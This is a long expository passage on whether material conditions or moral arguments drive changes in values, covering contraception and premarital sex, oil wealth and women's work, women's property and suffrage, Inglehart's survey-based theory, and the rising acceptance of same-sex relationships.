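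If contraception cuts the risk to 30%, her expected loss is only 18 points, but her parents would need to teach her 107 points of shame to stop her, since 0.3 × (60 + 107) is just over 50. They would lose more than 53 points by doing so, so they give up. Shame is now less useful because there is less harm to prevent, and less effective because she would feel it only if she gave birth, which she probably won't. In this example, parents first respond to better contraception by teaching more shame, and they stop teaching it only when the risk falls below about 44%.

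Once some girls stop feeling ashamed, their friends do too, which speeds up the change. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also add churches and governments to their model, which had to support poor mothers and their children. In this version, churches and governments decide how strongly to stigmatise an unmarried mother's parents by weighing the births this would prevent against the effort of persuading people. As contraception improves, they have less reason to stigmatise them.

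Some historical evidence supports the idea that preaching against premarital sex had financial motives. An English law of 1610 sent unmarried mothers to a house of correction for a year, but only if the parish might have to support the child. In New Haven, 69% of criminal cases between 1710 and 1750 concerned premarital sex. Evidence from France shows that a change in the law could alter behaviour without any new contraceptive. From 1804 the French authorities could not inquire who a child's father was, and at about the same time hospitals had to start accepting abandoned babies. By 1816 about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage, and the mothers abandoned more than half of these children. Pregnant women who came from elsewhere to hide in the city probably inflated the 40% figure.

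American girls in the 1990s also behaved roughly as the model predicts. Girls from richer families, who presumably had more to lose, were less likely to have had sex. In the top tenth of families by income, 47% of girls aged 15 to 19 had done so, compared with 70% in the bottom tenth.

Births outside marriage could rise while contraception was improving because many more girls were having premarital sex. If 6 girls in 100 have premarital sex and each runs a 70% risk of pregnancy, about 4 will become pregnant. If 75 do and the risk is 30%, more than 22 will. The risks are again invented, but the 6 and the 75 are the real figures for 1900 and the early twenty-first century.

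Opinion on premarital sex changed after behaviour did, as a material explanation predicts. In 1968, 15% of American women thought it was acceptable or only sometimes wrong, though about 40% of 19-year-olds had already had it. By 1983 the figures were 45% and 73%. The gap between opinion and behaviour overstates the delay, however, because the polls covered women of all ages, and many of those who disapproved must have been a generation or two older than the 19-year-olds.

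Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues set their model's parameters to match the modern United States and then showed that it could reproduce the rise in premarital sex. This shows that their mechanism could have caused the rise, but not that it did. They also take improvements in contraception as given, although by their own account the risk of pregnancy fell partly because the birth control movement taught people what to use. Margaret Sanger, who had campaigned for birth control since the 1910s, encouraged the scientists to develop the pill, and Katharine McCormick, a rich veteran of the suffrage movement, paid for most of the research. On this evidence, the pill was the immediate cause of some changes in values, but earlier moral arguments helped bring it about.

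### Oil wealth and women's jobs

Appliances and the pill both arrived in societies that were using more energy every decade, so these cases don't show whether the effect came from energy itself or from the work people do with it. Oil states make it possible to separate the two. Saudi Arabia uses roughly as much energy per person as the United States, but until the late 2010s only about one Saudi woman in five was in the labour force.

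The political scientist Michael Ross offered an explanation in *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008). Oil exports raise the value of a country's currency, which makes its other exports too expensive to sell. Textile mills and other light industries then close or never open, and in many poor countries these are the first employers to hire large numbers of women. Oil money also raises men's wages and pays for government benefits, so families have less need of a second income. With few women at work, few organise or enter politics, and the old laws survive. Ross found that countries with more oil tended to have fewer women in work and in parliament. He also contrasted oil-rich Algeria with its neighbours Morocco and Tunisia, which have little oil and many more women in textile factories.

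If Ross is right, energy changes the position of women only when it creates work for them. This is a serious problem for Morris's claim that energy capture determines values, though not for material explanations in general.

Critics thought that Ross had underrated culture and politics. Pippa Norris replied that long-standing religious traditions explain attitudes in the region better than oil does. Mounira Charrad pointed to the power that kin groups held when the North African states were formed. Tunisia supports her argument, because it banned polygamy and gave wives the right to seek a divorce in 1956, well before its textile exports took off. Women's employment can also be low in countries that produce little oil, such as Pakistan, which had the lowest rate in Alesina and colleagues' data, at 16% in 2000. Their estimate of the plough's effect did not shrink when they allowed for oil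 production and the mix of industries. Norway grew rich on oil while most of its women went out to work, largely in public services that face no foreign competition.

Saudi Arabia has since changed course without giving up oil. After the government relaxed its restrictions, women's participation in the labour force rose to about 35% within a few years. Lower oil prices from 2014 had given the government a reason to relax them, as Ross might have predicted. But Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2020 that most young married Saudi men in their surveys already thought women should be free to work outside the home, and wrongly believed that other men disagreed. They had been following a convention that most of them privately rejected. Those who learned the truth became more willing to help their wives find jobs, though nobody had given them a new moral argument or changed what they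 would earn.

### Property and votes

In nineteenth-century England, a husband owned most of what his wife earned or inherited. Parliament ended this in two main steps, in 1870 and 1882, and most American states did the same during the century. Only men could vote for these legislators, so men gave up a good deal of power before women could force them to.

Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt asked in 2009 what men gained by giving wives more legal power. In their model, every man would like full power over his own wife, but he would like his daughters' husbands to have less power over them. He also expects mothers to spend more than fathers on children's education, so if other men's wives have more say, his own children will find better-educated people to marry. When schooling matters little, these gains are too small to outweigh his loss of power at home. As technology makes schooling more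 valuable, he eventually votes for a law that binds every husband, including himself. Doepke and Tertilt found that public debate in Britain and the United States shifted over the century from the rights of husbands towards the needs of children.

The model is an ingenious explanation of why men might agree to a reform that otherwise looks like pure generosity, but it does not explain where the demand for reform came from. More than 20,000 people petitioned the British Parliament for married women's property rights in 1856, fourteen years before the first act. The model also fits Germany and France poorly. Germany had mass schooling earlier than England, yet its civil code of 1900 still gave a husband control of the property his wife brought to the marriage, and that rule lasted until the 1950s. French children needed schooling at least as much as English children did, but until 1965 a husband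 in France could legally object to his wife's taking a job.

Argument played a clearer role in the campaigns for the vote. In 1867 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed giving women the vote on the same terms as men and lost by 196 to 73. In 1917 the Commons approved votes for women, with a higher age limit than for men, by 385 to 55. The case for women's suffrage had hardly changed in those fifty years, but women had built large organisations, some had gone to prison, and many had done war work that the government badly needed. This gave them leverage that Mill's supporters had lacked, so the British result cannot show what argument alone would have achieved.

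In other countries, women's suffrage does not fit a simple material pattern. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when its economy depended mainly on farm exports, after nearly a quarter of its adult women of European descent signed a petition for it. Finland, which was also largely agricultural, followed in 1906. Swiss men rejected votes for women by two to one in 1959, when Switzerland was far richer and more industrial than New Zealand or Finland had been when they adopted women's suffrage.

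Swiss men voted again in 1971 and approved women's suffrage by almost the same margin by which they had rejected it twelve years earlier. It is hard to name a material change in those years large enough to explain the reversal, and women had no votes to withhold. But they could make an embarrassing case against the government, which proposed in the late 1960s to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exemption for its treatment of women. Women's organisations protested in the capital. Incentives help explain why so many Swiss men could accept the change by 1971, but not why they had refused it for so long after men in poorer countries had agreed. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept refusing women a vote in local affairs until a federal court overruled them in 1990.

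## Security, wealth and values in international surveys

For the past half-century, researchers have been able to ask people directly what they believe, whereas historians of abolition and footbinding have to infer it from petitions, laws and elderly people's memories. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used survey answers to build the best-known theory linking values to wealth, and other researchers have since tested it with the same kind of data.

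### Scarcity and upbringing

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) starts from two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about whatever they need most urgently. Someone who fears hunger or violence wants food and protection above all, while someone who has always had both cares more about freedom, esteem and self-expression. The socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them. An economic boom therefore does little to a society's values at first. The values change slowly from fifteen or twenty years later, as the children of the boom begin to vote and replace their elders.

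Inglehart attributes changes in values to how secure people feel, which depends on the welfare state as well as on income. His theory is close to the mirror model with a delay of a generation. It differs from the affordability model because, in his account, security changes what people want whether or not anyone gives them reasons.

In 1970, interviewers in six West European countries asked people to choose the two most important of four goals, which were keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Inglehart called people who picked the first two "materialists", people who picked the last two "post-materialists" and everyone else mixed. The question is about priorities, which are not quite the same as moral views. A pensioner who worries about prices may think censorship just as wrong as a student does.

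The World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered more than a hundred countries, includes questions about morality. Inglehart used it to place societies on a scale from "survival" to "self-expression" values. At the survival end, more people agree that men have a greater right to scarce jobs, that hard work is among the most important things to teach a child, and that people need to be very careful about trusting others. A second scale runs from "traditional" values, such as religion, respect for authority and national pride, to "secular-rational" ones.

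### Following generations

In 1970, materialists over 65 outnumbered post-materialists of the same age by more than 12 to 1, while among people under 25, post-materialists were slightly ahead. In 1971 Inglehart predicted that the balance would shift as the older generations died, a process called cohort replacement. But the gap could also have meant that people become more materialist as they age, in which case the overall balance would stay the same.

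Researchers tell these apart by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next. In this invented example, each age group is a third of adults, and the figures show how many hold a particular value.

| Age group | First survey | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 20% | 50% |
| Middle | 40% | 70% |
| Youngest | 60% | 90% |
| All adults | 40% | 70% |

By the second survey the original oldest group has died. The middle group, now the oldest, has gone from 40% to 50%, and the youngest group, now in the middle, has gone from 60% to 70%. These two groups make up two-thirds of the population and each rose by 10 points, so their changes of mind add about 7 points to the average. The other 23 points come from replacing the oldest group, at 20%, with a new youngest group at 90%.

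Inglehart tracked birth cohorts through 35 years of surveys. He found no general tendency for people to become more materialist as they aged, and most cohorts ended slightly more post-materialist than they began. Inflation temporarily pushed every cohort towards materialism. In the early 1970s there were four materialists for every post-materialist in the six countries surveyed, and by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. Inglehart's theory had predicted this shift decades earlier, and few theories of changing values have made a correct prediction so far in advance.

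The method cannot conclusively separate the effects of ageing, birth cohort and historical period, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. If ageing made people more materialist while changing conditions made everyone less materialist by the same amount, each cohort's values would still appear stable. Inglehart's best evidence against this possibility comes from poor countries that had seen little growth in five decades. Young and old people there gave similar answers, whereas an effect of ageing should appear in every country.

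Cohort replacement is too slow to explain some of the changes Inglehart reports. In five of the countries, the share of people who thought men had more right to scarce jobs than women did fell from 34% to 23% in the decade after 1990. In ten years, about a sixth of the adult population dies and is replaced by people coming of age. For replacement alone to cause an 11-point fall, agreement would have had to be about 66 points higher among those who died than among those who replaced them. Many living adults must have changed their answers, and Inglehart accepts that replacement was not the only factor.

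The shift toward post-materialist values also slowed. West Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born in the two decades before them, and perhaps slightly less. Inglehart attributes this to stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. The slowdown fits the scarcity hypothesis, but it is a mild version of the fifth test because security stopped rising but did not collapse.

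Critics have questioned both how post-materialism is measured and whether economic security in youth causes it. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the survey's four goals include fighting inflation but not unemployment. When inflation is low and unemployment is high, people worried about the economy have no suitable economic goal to choose and may pick a post-materialist one by default. In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (1993), Duch and Taylor found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers. The answers instead reflected economic conditions at the time of the interview, and education explained why young people scored higher on post-materialism.

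Inglehart regards education as one of the best available indicators of a secure upbringing, so the explanations based on security and education overlap. What people are taught may not matter much if security itself changes values, but if education changes them, the moral arguments students encounter at school and university could be part of the cause, even if a country has to be fairly rich to send them there.

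### Equally rich countries with different values

Across countries, the correlation between national income and post-materialism was 0.64, so income accounts for about 41% of the variation. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia. Post-materialists outnumbered materialists by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden, which was poorer than the United States but had a much larger welfare state.

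In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) used surveys of 65 societies, home to three-quarters of the world's people, to examine differences in values that income doesn't explain. They found that economic development goes with more tolerance, trust and political participation. But countries at the same level of development differed according to whether their heritage was Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist. The United States was the most striking exception to the effect of wealth, since Americans were about as religious and as proud of their country as people in much poorer places.

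Individual belief does not explain most of this. People of different religions in the same country differed much less than people in different countries did. Inglehart and Baker conclude that a religious tradition becomes part of a national culture, which schools and mass media pass on to everybody. The children of immigrants from plough societies also kept old attitudes, but they seem to have learned them at home.

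These results fit poorly with the mirror model, but those for the communist group are harder to interpret. Communist governments ruled most of these countries for only forty to seventy years, so even a fairly recent heritage can affect a society's values. Most of the surveys also took place soon after those governments fell, when many people had lost their jobs and savings, so part of what looks like a communist tradition may be the effect of insecurity.

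### How often adults change their minds

Following a cohort shows only its average, which can stay the same when individuals change in opposite directions. Researchers therefore also use panels, in which they interview the same people several times.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of why people's survey answers change. In the first, adults update their views when they learn something new. In the second, they settle their views early in life, and most later changes in their answers are temporary. Panel data can help distinguish the two. Suppose one group answers yes and then no to the same question, while another answers no and then yes. If people update their views, the second group should be more likely to say yes in a third interview. If both groups have settled views and only their answers fluctuate,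 they should be equally likely to say yes.

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey applied this idea to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from an American survey that interviewed people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted somewhat better with the idea that people's views are settled. Most changes did not last. Lasting change was more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues. Kiley and Vaisey later tried another method on more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence that views are settled.

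Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. If one adult in 200 moved permanently in the same direction each year, the shift would be only 2 percentage points after four years, which is easy to miss, but 20 points after forty. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels to challenge the view that lasting change is rare after youth, noting evidence that attitudes change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they ask whether people change instead of how much. It describes the general finding as a low rate of lasting change, with occasional large shifts.

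Men's support for women's suffrage in Switzerland roughly doubled in the twelve years between the country's two votes on it, from one-third to two-thirds. About a fifth of adults are replaced in that time, so even if every man who died had opposed the reform and every new voter supported it, support would have risen by only 20 points. Unless very different men turned out for the second vote, many men changed their minds. Suffrage was a prominent public issue, and Kiley and Vaisey would expect more lasting change than usual on such issues.

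If most adults seldom change their values, moral argument will mainly persuade the young. A campaign could then look like a failure for twenty years and still succeed. Cohort replacement describes how a new view spreads through a population, but it does not explain why the young adopted it. They may have grown up safer than their parents or heard better arguments.

### Did secularisation come before growth?

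Inglehart's theory implies that new values follow prosperity. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018) tested this order for religion in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*. There were no worldwide surveys of values in 1910, so they estimated past values from surveys conducted in 109 countries between 1990 and 2014. They grouped respondents by decade of birth and used the answers of people born in the 1920s, for example, to represent the 1920s. This method works only if the differences between generations stay the same as everyone ages. In about nine-tenths of the countries they could check, they found no evidence that these differences had changed.

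They then tested whether income predicted secularisation one, two or three decades later, or the reverse, controlling for the earlier level of the outcome. Earlier income did not predict later secularisation, but a one-standard-deviation increase in secularisation predicted $1,000 more income per person after ten years, $2,800 more after twenty and $5,000 more after thirty, in 1990 dollars.

When Ruck and colleagues added a measure of tolerance, based on attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion, tolerance predicted economic growth and secularisation no longer did. Secularisation therefore probably did not make countries richer. Ruck and colleagues suggest that tolerant societies let more people, especially women, take part in the economy. Morris makes a similar claim about liberalism.

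Ruck and colleagues stress that secularization could have come before economic growth without causing it. In the University of Bristol's *Secular countries can expect future economic growth, confirms new study*, Bentley says a third factor could have driven both changes at different speeds. They doubt that this factor was technology, because it is hard to see how technology could affect religion faster than it affects income. But vaccines and clean water can make life much safer before they raise incomes. Inglehart's theory is about security, not income, so it could be consistent with their result.

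The way the study dates values is a bigger worry. A Spaniard born in 1950 grew up during the boom of the 1960s, which may have made her less religious. The method assigns her views to the 1950s, so the boom appears to come after the secularisation it may have caused. Ruck and colleagues tried dating each generation's values ten and twenty years later and got the same order, which answers much of this objection. Their secularisation series is also so smooth that its earlier levels explain nearly all of its variation, which left very little for income to explain. The study makes it harder to claim that growth has to come first, but reconstructed opinions are a weak basis for ruling out any effect of growth on religion.

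### Are countries becoming more alike?

If wealth produces the same values everywhere, countries' values should become more alike as they get rich. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in 2024 with World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries. They calculated each country's average answer for each of 40 values and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread increased for 27 values.

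Differences between countries grew most on questions about individual freedom and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, the spread between countries rose by 61% on whether euthanasia is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. When the survey was first conducted in Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

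One objection is that different countries took part in different years. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly after that. The divergence seems to have slowed and may have stopped.

Growing differences in values between countries do not by themselves refute Inglehart. If rich countries change first and poorer ones follow forty years later, the gap will grow before it shrinks. Survey questions with fixed scales exaggerate this growth, because countries' answers cannot differ much while nearly everyone in all of them condemns the practice in question.

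Countries that grew at similar rates provide a better test of the theory, and they fit it less well. Between 2000 and 2020, wealth per person rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong, but Canadians came to put less weight on teaching children to work hard, while people in Hong Kong came to put more. Inglehart counts hard work as a survival value, so under his theory people in Hong Kong should have put less weight on it as they grew richer. A generational delay does not easily explain the difference, because Hong Kong was already prosperous by the 1980s and Inglehart estimates that the delay should be only fifteen or twenty years.

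Throughout the four decades, countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values. Richer countries also stood further from the world average, a pattern that was clear in Europe, weaker in Asia and absent in Africa. Values converged among neighbouring countries while diverging worldwide. A country's income therefore indicates its present values fairly well, but its growth does not reliably show how those values will change unless one also knows the region.

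These data end in 2022. A more recent study, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of behaviour. It found that the rules have loosened. It attributes the differences between societies to their priorities, which leaves open whether wealth shaped those priorities.

The World Values Survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and runs until the end of 2026. Some countries have already released results. In Greece, the research organisation diaNEOsis reports more interest in politics than in the previous wave. In Britain, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, announced a £1 million grant for a survey in 2026. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outlines that study's new wave.

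Greece could provide a rare version of the fifth test. Its economy shrank by about a quarter after 2008, and Greeks now in their twenties were children at the time. If Inglehart is right, they should care more about order and prices than Greeks in their forties did at the same age.

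## The acceptance of same-sex relationships

Few opinions have changed as fast as Americans' views on same-sex marriage. In 1988, about one in ten adults agreed that gay couples should have the right to marry and roughly seven in ten disagreed, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans, according to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025). Those figures come from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The polling company Gallup began asking a different question in 1996. Recent figures in this section come mainly from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

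| Year | Same-sex marriage should be legal | Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | not asked |
| 2001 | – | 40% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | 71% | 64% |
| 2024 | 69% | about 64% |
| 2025 | 68% | about 64% |
| 2026 | 65% | 62% |

Most of the recent decline happened among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in May 2026. Independents' support fell six points to 67%, while Democrats' stayed at 87%. Chance could explain part of a six-point drop between two polls, but the Public Religion Research Institute also found a drop, from 69% in 2022 to 65%, according to Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*. The law has barely changed so far, though legislators in at least 11 states have introduced measures calling for a ban. Most of these stalled, according to Los Angeles Times'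 *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026).

Cohort replacement explains only a minority of the long rise in American support for same-sex marriage. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed the years from 1988 to 2006, when opposition fell from 71% to 52%. She attributed about a third of the change to new generations replacing old ones and two-thirds to people revising their views. Support then rose faster, from 40% to 60% in Gallup's polls between 2009 and 2015. Replacement could have added at most 10 of those 20 points, since only about a tenth of adults are replaced in six years.

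The fall in support since 2022 must also have come from people changing their minds. Younger adults are still more supportive than older ones, so generational replacement alone would have raised support.

### Which side has the better arguments

Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson proposed in 2019 that moral arguments drive changes like this one. They started from a finding in psychology that political liberals judge right and wrong mostly by harm and fairness, while conservatives give similar weight to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An argument about fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, but one about purity will fail to persuade many liberals.

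To test this, they needed to know which arguments support which opinions, so they asked ordinary people. Each participant answered a moral question, such as whether to allow the death penalty, and ticked the arguments on a list that applied to his answer. He then ticked the ones he would expect from someone who had given the opposite answer. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if people tick harm and fairness arguments for it more often than for the opposite opinion.

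In an invented example, 60% of participants say that harm is a reason to allow same-sex marriage and 70% say that fairness is. Only 20% and 10% say the same about forbidding it. The advantage of allowing it is the average of the two differences:

((0.6 − 0.2) + (0.7 − 0.1)) / 2 = 0.5.

In the group's American surveys, the real figure is about 0.47. Banning pornography, keeping the death penalty and allowing abortion for any reason all score within 0.05 of zero, because people see arguments about harm or fairness on both sides.

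*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021) describes a survey of 568 Americans about 98 questions. Participants mostly didn't claim the good arguments for their own side. Liberals and conservatives matched arguments to opinions almost identically, and so did men and women. Opponents of same-sex marriage seem able to see that the case for it is about fairness.

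The 2019 study compared these scores with American opinion on 74 issues between 1972 and 2016. Opinions with an advantage gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage gained it faster. Nautilus quotes the researchers' conclusion that this is why gay rights and racial equality advanced faster than abortion rights or affirmative action. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, a later analysis of 35 American policies, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trend, so the scores account for about 62% of the variation in trends.

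### How an argument is supposed to spread

The theory needs to explain why conservatives change their views too, since arguments on either side appeal to them equally. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a simple model, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose there are 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and half of each group supports same-sex marriage. Everyone hears an argument from one randomly chosen person. Of the 50 liberals who are opposed, 25 hear an argument in favour, and a fifth of those, 5 people, change their minds. Of the 50 liberals in favour, 25 hear an argument against, but these arguments work less well on liberals and only 2 switch. Support among liberals rises to 53. Among conservatives, 5 people switch each way, so support stays at 50. In the next round, conservatives hear slightly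 more arguments in favour than against, because more people now hold that view, and support among conservatives begins to rise too.

In general, let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, *q* the share of liberals in the population, and *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* the share of everyone who holds it. The chance of hearing an argument in each round is *d*, the usual chance of being persuaded by an opposing one is *s*, and the argument advantage is *a*. Then in each round

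change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*).

The second equation fits badly with the 18-point fall in Republicans' support since 2022, during which Democrats' support stayed at 87%. It implies that conservatives' support keeps rising as long as it is below liberals' support. Even if conservatives stopped listening to liberals altogether, the model would predict no change in their support, not a fall. Republicans are not quite the same people as the model's conservatives, and some people have joined or left the party since 2022. But support has also fallen nationally, on the issue that the theory was supposed to explain best. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) contains forecasts up to 2030 based on the assumption that opinions with an advantage keep gaining support.

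Gallup links the fall to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. The share of Republicans who accept changing one's gender fell from 22% to 5% between 2021 and 2026, so same-sex marriage may have lost support by association with a less popular cause. A material explanation is no more convincing. Inflation was high in 2022, and Inglehart would expect that to make people less tolerant, but Democrats faced the same prices as Republicans, so inflation alone doesn't explain the difference between the parties.

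### The theory outside America

The 2025 study tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies. It used international surveys to measure trends in opinion, and 965 people in the United States and Greece rated the arguments. Americans and Greeks rated them almost identically. The correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63. Homosexuality had the largest advantage and the fastest change. The odds that someone called it justifiable nearly doubled every ten years, which would raise acceptance in a country from 20% to about 32% in a decade.

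| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds of agreement multiplied each decade by |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 |
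| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the prediction about immigrants' rights failed because people became more worried as the number of migrants grew, which a theory about fixed arguments cannot capture. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that changing circumstances can overpower a good argument.

The theory's success is also less general than the overall correlation suggests. Sixteen of the 33 issues concern sex, marriage, gender roles or abortion. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.9 for these issues but only about 0.1 for the other seventeen, or 0.3 without immigrants' rights. This division was made after the fact, and seventeen issues are not many. Still, the theory does best on sex and the family, where contraception and women's employment offer a rival explanation. The American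 studies are stronger on this point because they also cover race, policing and free speech.

### Arguments or a prior commitment

People may have come to care more about harm and fairness. If growing security had this effect, as Inglehart's theory suggests, opinion would change fastest on the issues with the largest argument advantage even if nobody heard an argument. Strimling and colleagues reply that no other theory has explained why some norms change faster than others. That is true, but combining Inglehart's theory with their scores gives much the same prediction. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether people in the 1970s already cared as much about harm and fairness as people do now, and the standard questionnaire for measuring this did not exist then.

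The scores may partly be a result of the change in opinion. The researchers collected them after opinion had shifted, from people who had spent years hearing same-sex marriage described as a matter of equal rights. In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant led a campaign called Save Our Children against a gay rights ordinance in Dade County, Florida. She argued from harm, claiming that homosexuals recruited children, and voters repealed the ordinance by more than two to one. A survey that year might have found a much smaller advantage for gay rights. Young and old participants rate the arguments similarly today, which is some evidence that the change didn't shape the scores, but the older participants have also lived through it.

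Experiments provide more direct evidence. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about harm and fairness were generally more persuasive than other kinds, especially among liberals. Earlier experiments had mixed results, though, and changing an answer just after reading an argument is not the same as changing one's mind permanently. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discuss politics hold more liberal moral opinions than liberals who seldom do, while the difference is small among conservatives. The model can explain this pattern, but it could also arise because people with stronger commitments discuss politics more.

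The arguments are also old. *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress* observes that the moral arguments people cite look much like ones that were known long before, and suggests that people mostly use them to justify what they already do. Gay rights fits this description fairly well. In 1897 the doctor Magnus Hirschfeld began a petition to repeal Germany's law against sex between men, arguing that consenting adults harmed nobody. Thousands of prominent people signed it. A parliamentary committee voted for repeal in 1929, but parliament never acted on it, and the Nazis made the law harsher in 1935. Germany was one of the most industrial countries in the world throughout this period. By the third of the five tests, something besides the argument must have changed before it succeeded.

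### Coming out

More people came to know someone gay. When the Pew Research Center polled supporters of same-sex marriage in 2013, 28% said they had once opposed it. About a third of those former opponents said they had changed because they knew someone gay, and far fewer mentioned equal rights. But people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds. Gay people also tend to come out first to those they expect to be kind, so some of the apparent effect of contact is tolerance that already existed.

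*Coming Out in America* (2019), by the economists Raquel Fernández, Sahar Parsa and Martina Viarengo, proposes that the AIDS epidemic pushed people to come out regardless of how tolerant their neighbours were. Before the epidemic, a gay man could often protect his job by keeping quiet. Once his friends were dying and the government was slow to respond, silence did much more harm. Gay people organised and raised money, and politicians had more reason to seek their votes. Bill Clinton promised during his 1992 presidential campaign to let them serve openly in the armed forces, and the dispute over that promise kept the subject in the news for months.

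The timing fits this explanation. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who thought sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong stayed at 70% or more from 1973 to 1991, then dropped to about two-thirds by 1993. Fernández and her colleagues also found that opinion changed more in states with higher rates of AIDS. They estimate that if the less affected states had matched the average AIDS rate of the more affected ones, approval there would have risen 50% more than it did between the 1970s and the 1990s.

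The more affected states included New York and California, which already had large gay communities and might have changed faster anyway. The epidemic is also unlikely to have created sympathy by itself. In Britain, the share of people who thought homosexual relations were always wrong rose from 50% in 1983 to 64% in 1987, as fear of AIDS spread, and fell only afterwards. Gay people's response to the disease seems to have mattered more than the disease itself. Much of that response was argument, but they argued as people's sons and colleagues, and they had votes and money to support their case.

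### Conversations on the doorstep

Experiments can separate the effects of argument and personal contact better than historical evidence can. After California's voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008, campaigners in Los Angeles developed a method called deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask voters about their experiences, listen without judging and tell a story of their own. In 2014 *Science* published a study claiming that these conversations produced a lasting increase in support for same-sex marriage, but retracted it the next year after the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, with Peter Aronow, found serious irregularities in the data.

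Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial in Miami, published in 2016. Canvassers spoke with 501 voters for about ten minutes each, some about transgender people and some, for comparison, about recycling. Many in the first group recalled times when others had judged them for being different. Three months later, the first group still felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a 100-point scale, than the comparison group did.

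In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three larger experiments, in which canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the immigration experiment, some conversations used only arguments, while others also included an exchange of stories. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but adding stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. On a question that divides voters evenly, a shift that size would move about three voters in a hundred to the other side.

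This is probably the best evidence against moral argument as an independent cause of the change, but it has limits. The experiment was about immigrants, an issue on which Strimling's theory also failed. Classroom experiments on eating meat have had more success with argument. Slow persuasion would also be hard to detect in a trial. Support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022, so a year of argument needed to produce a net gain of only one or two people in a hundred. A voter who remembers how it felt to be judged unfairly may also be working out the fairness argument for himself.

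### Wage labour and rich countries that disapprove

People needed a way to live as gay before they could come out, and the historian John D'Emilio argued in *Capitalism and Gay Identity* (1983) that wage labour provided it. In colonial New England, a household grew or made most of what it used, and an adult could hardly survive without a family. Some men had sex with men, and courts punished them for it, but nobody could build a life around that preference. Once people could earn wages, they could live alone in a city, and by 1900 the larger American cities had bars and clubs where gay people met. The Second World War then took millions of young people away from home to live among others of their own sex.

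D'Emilio thought capitalism had taken away the family's economic role while encouraging people to depend on the family for affection, so they blamed gay people when families broke up. He did not claim that capitalism made the majority tolerant. His theory explains why there was a minority that could organise and argue, but not the timing of acceptance, since most Americans had lived on wages for generations before opinion moved in the 1990s.

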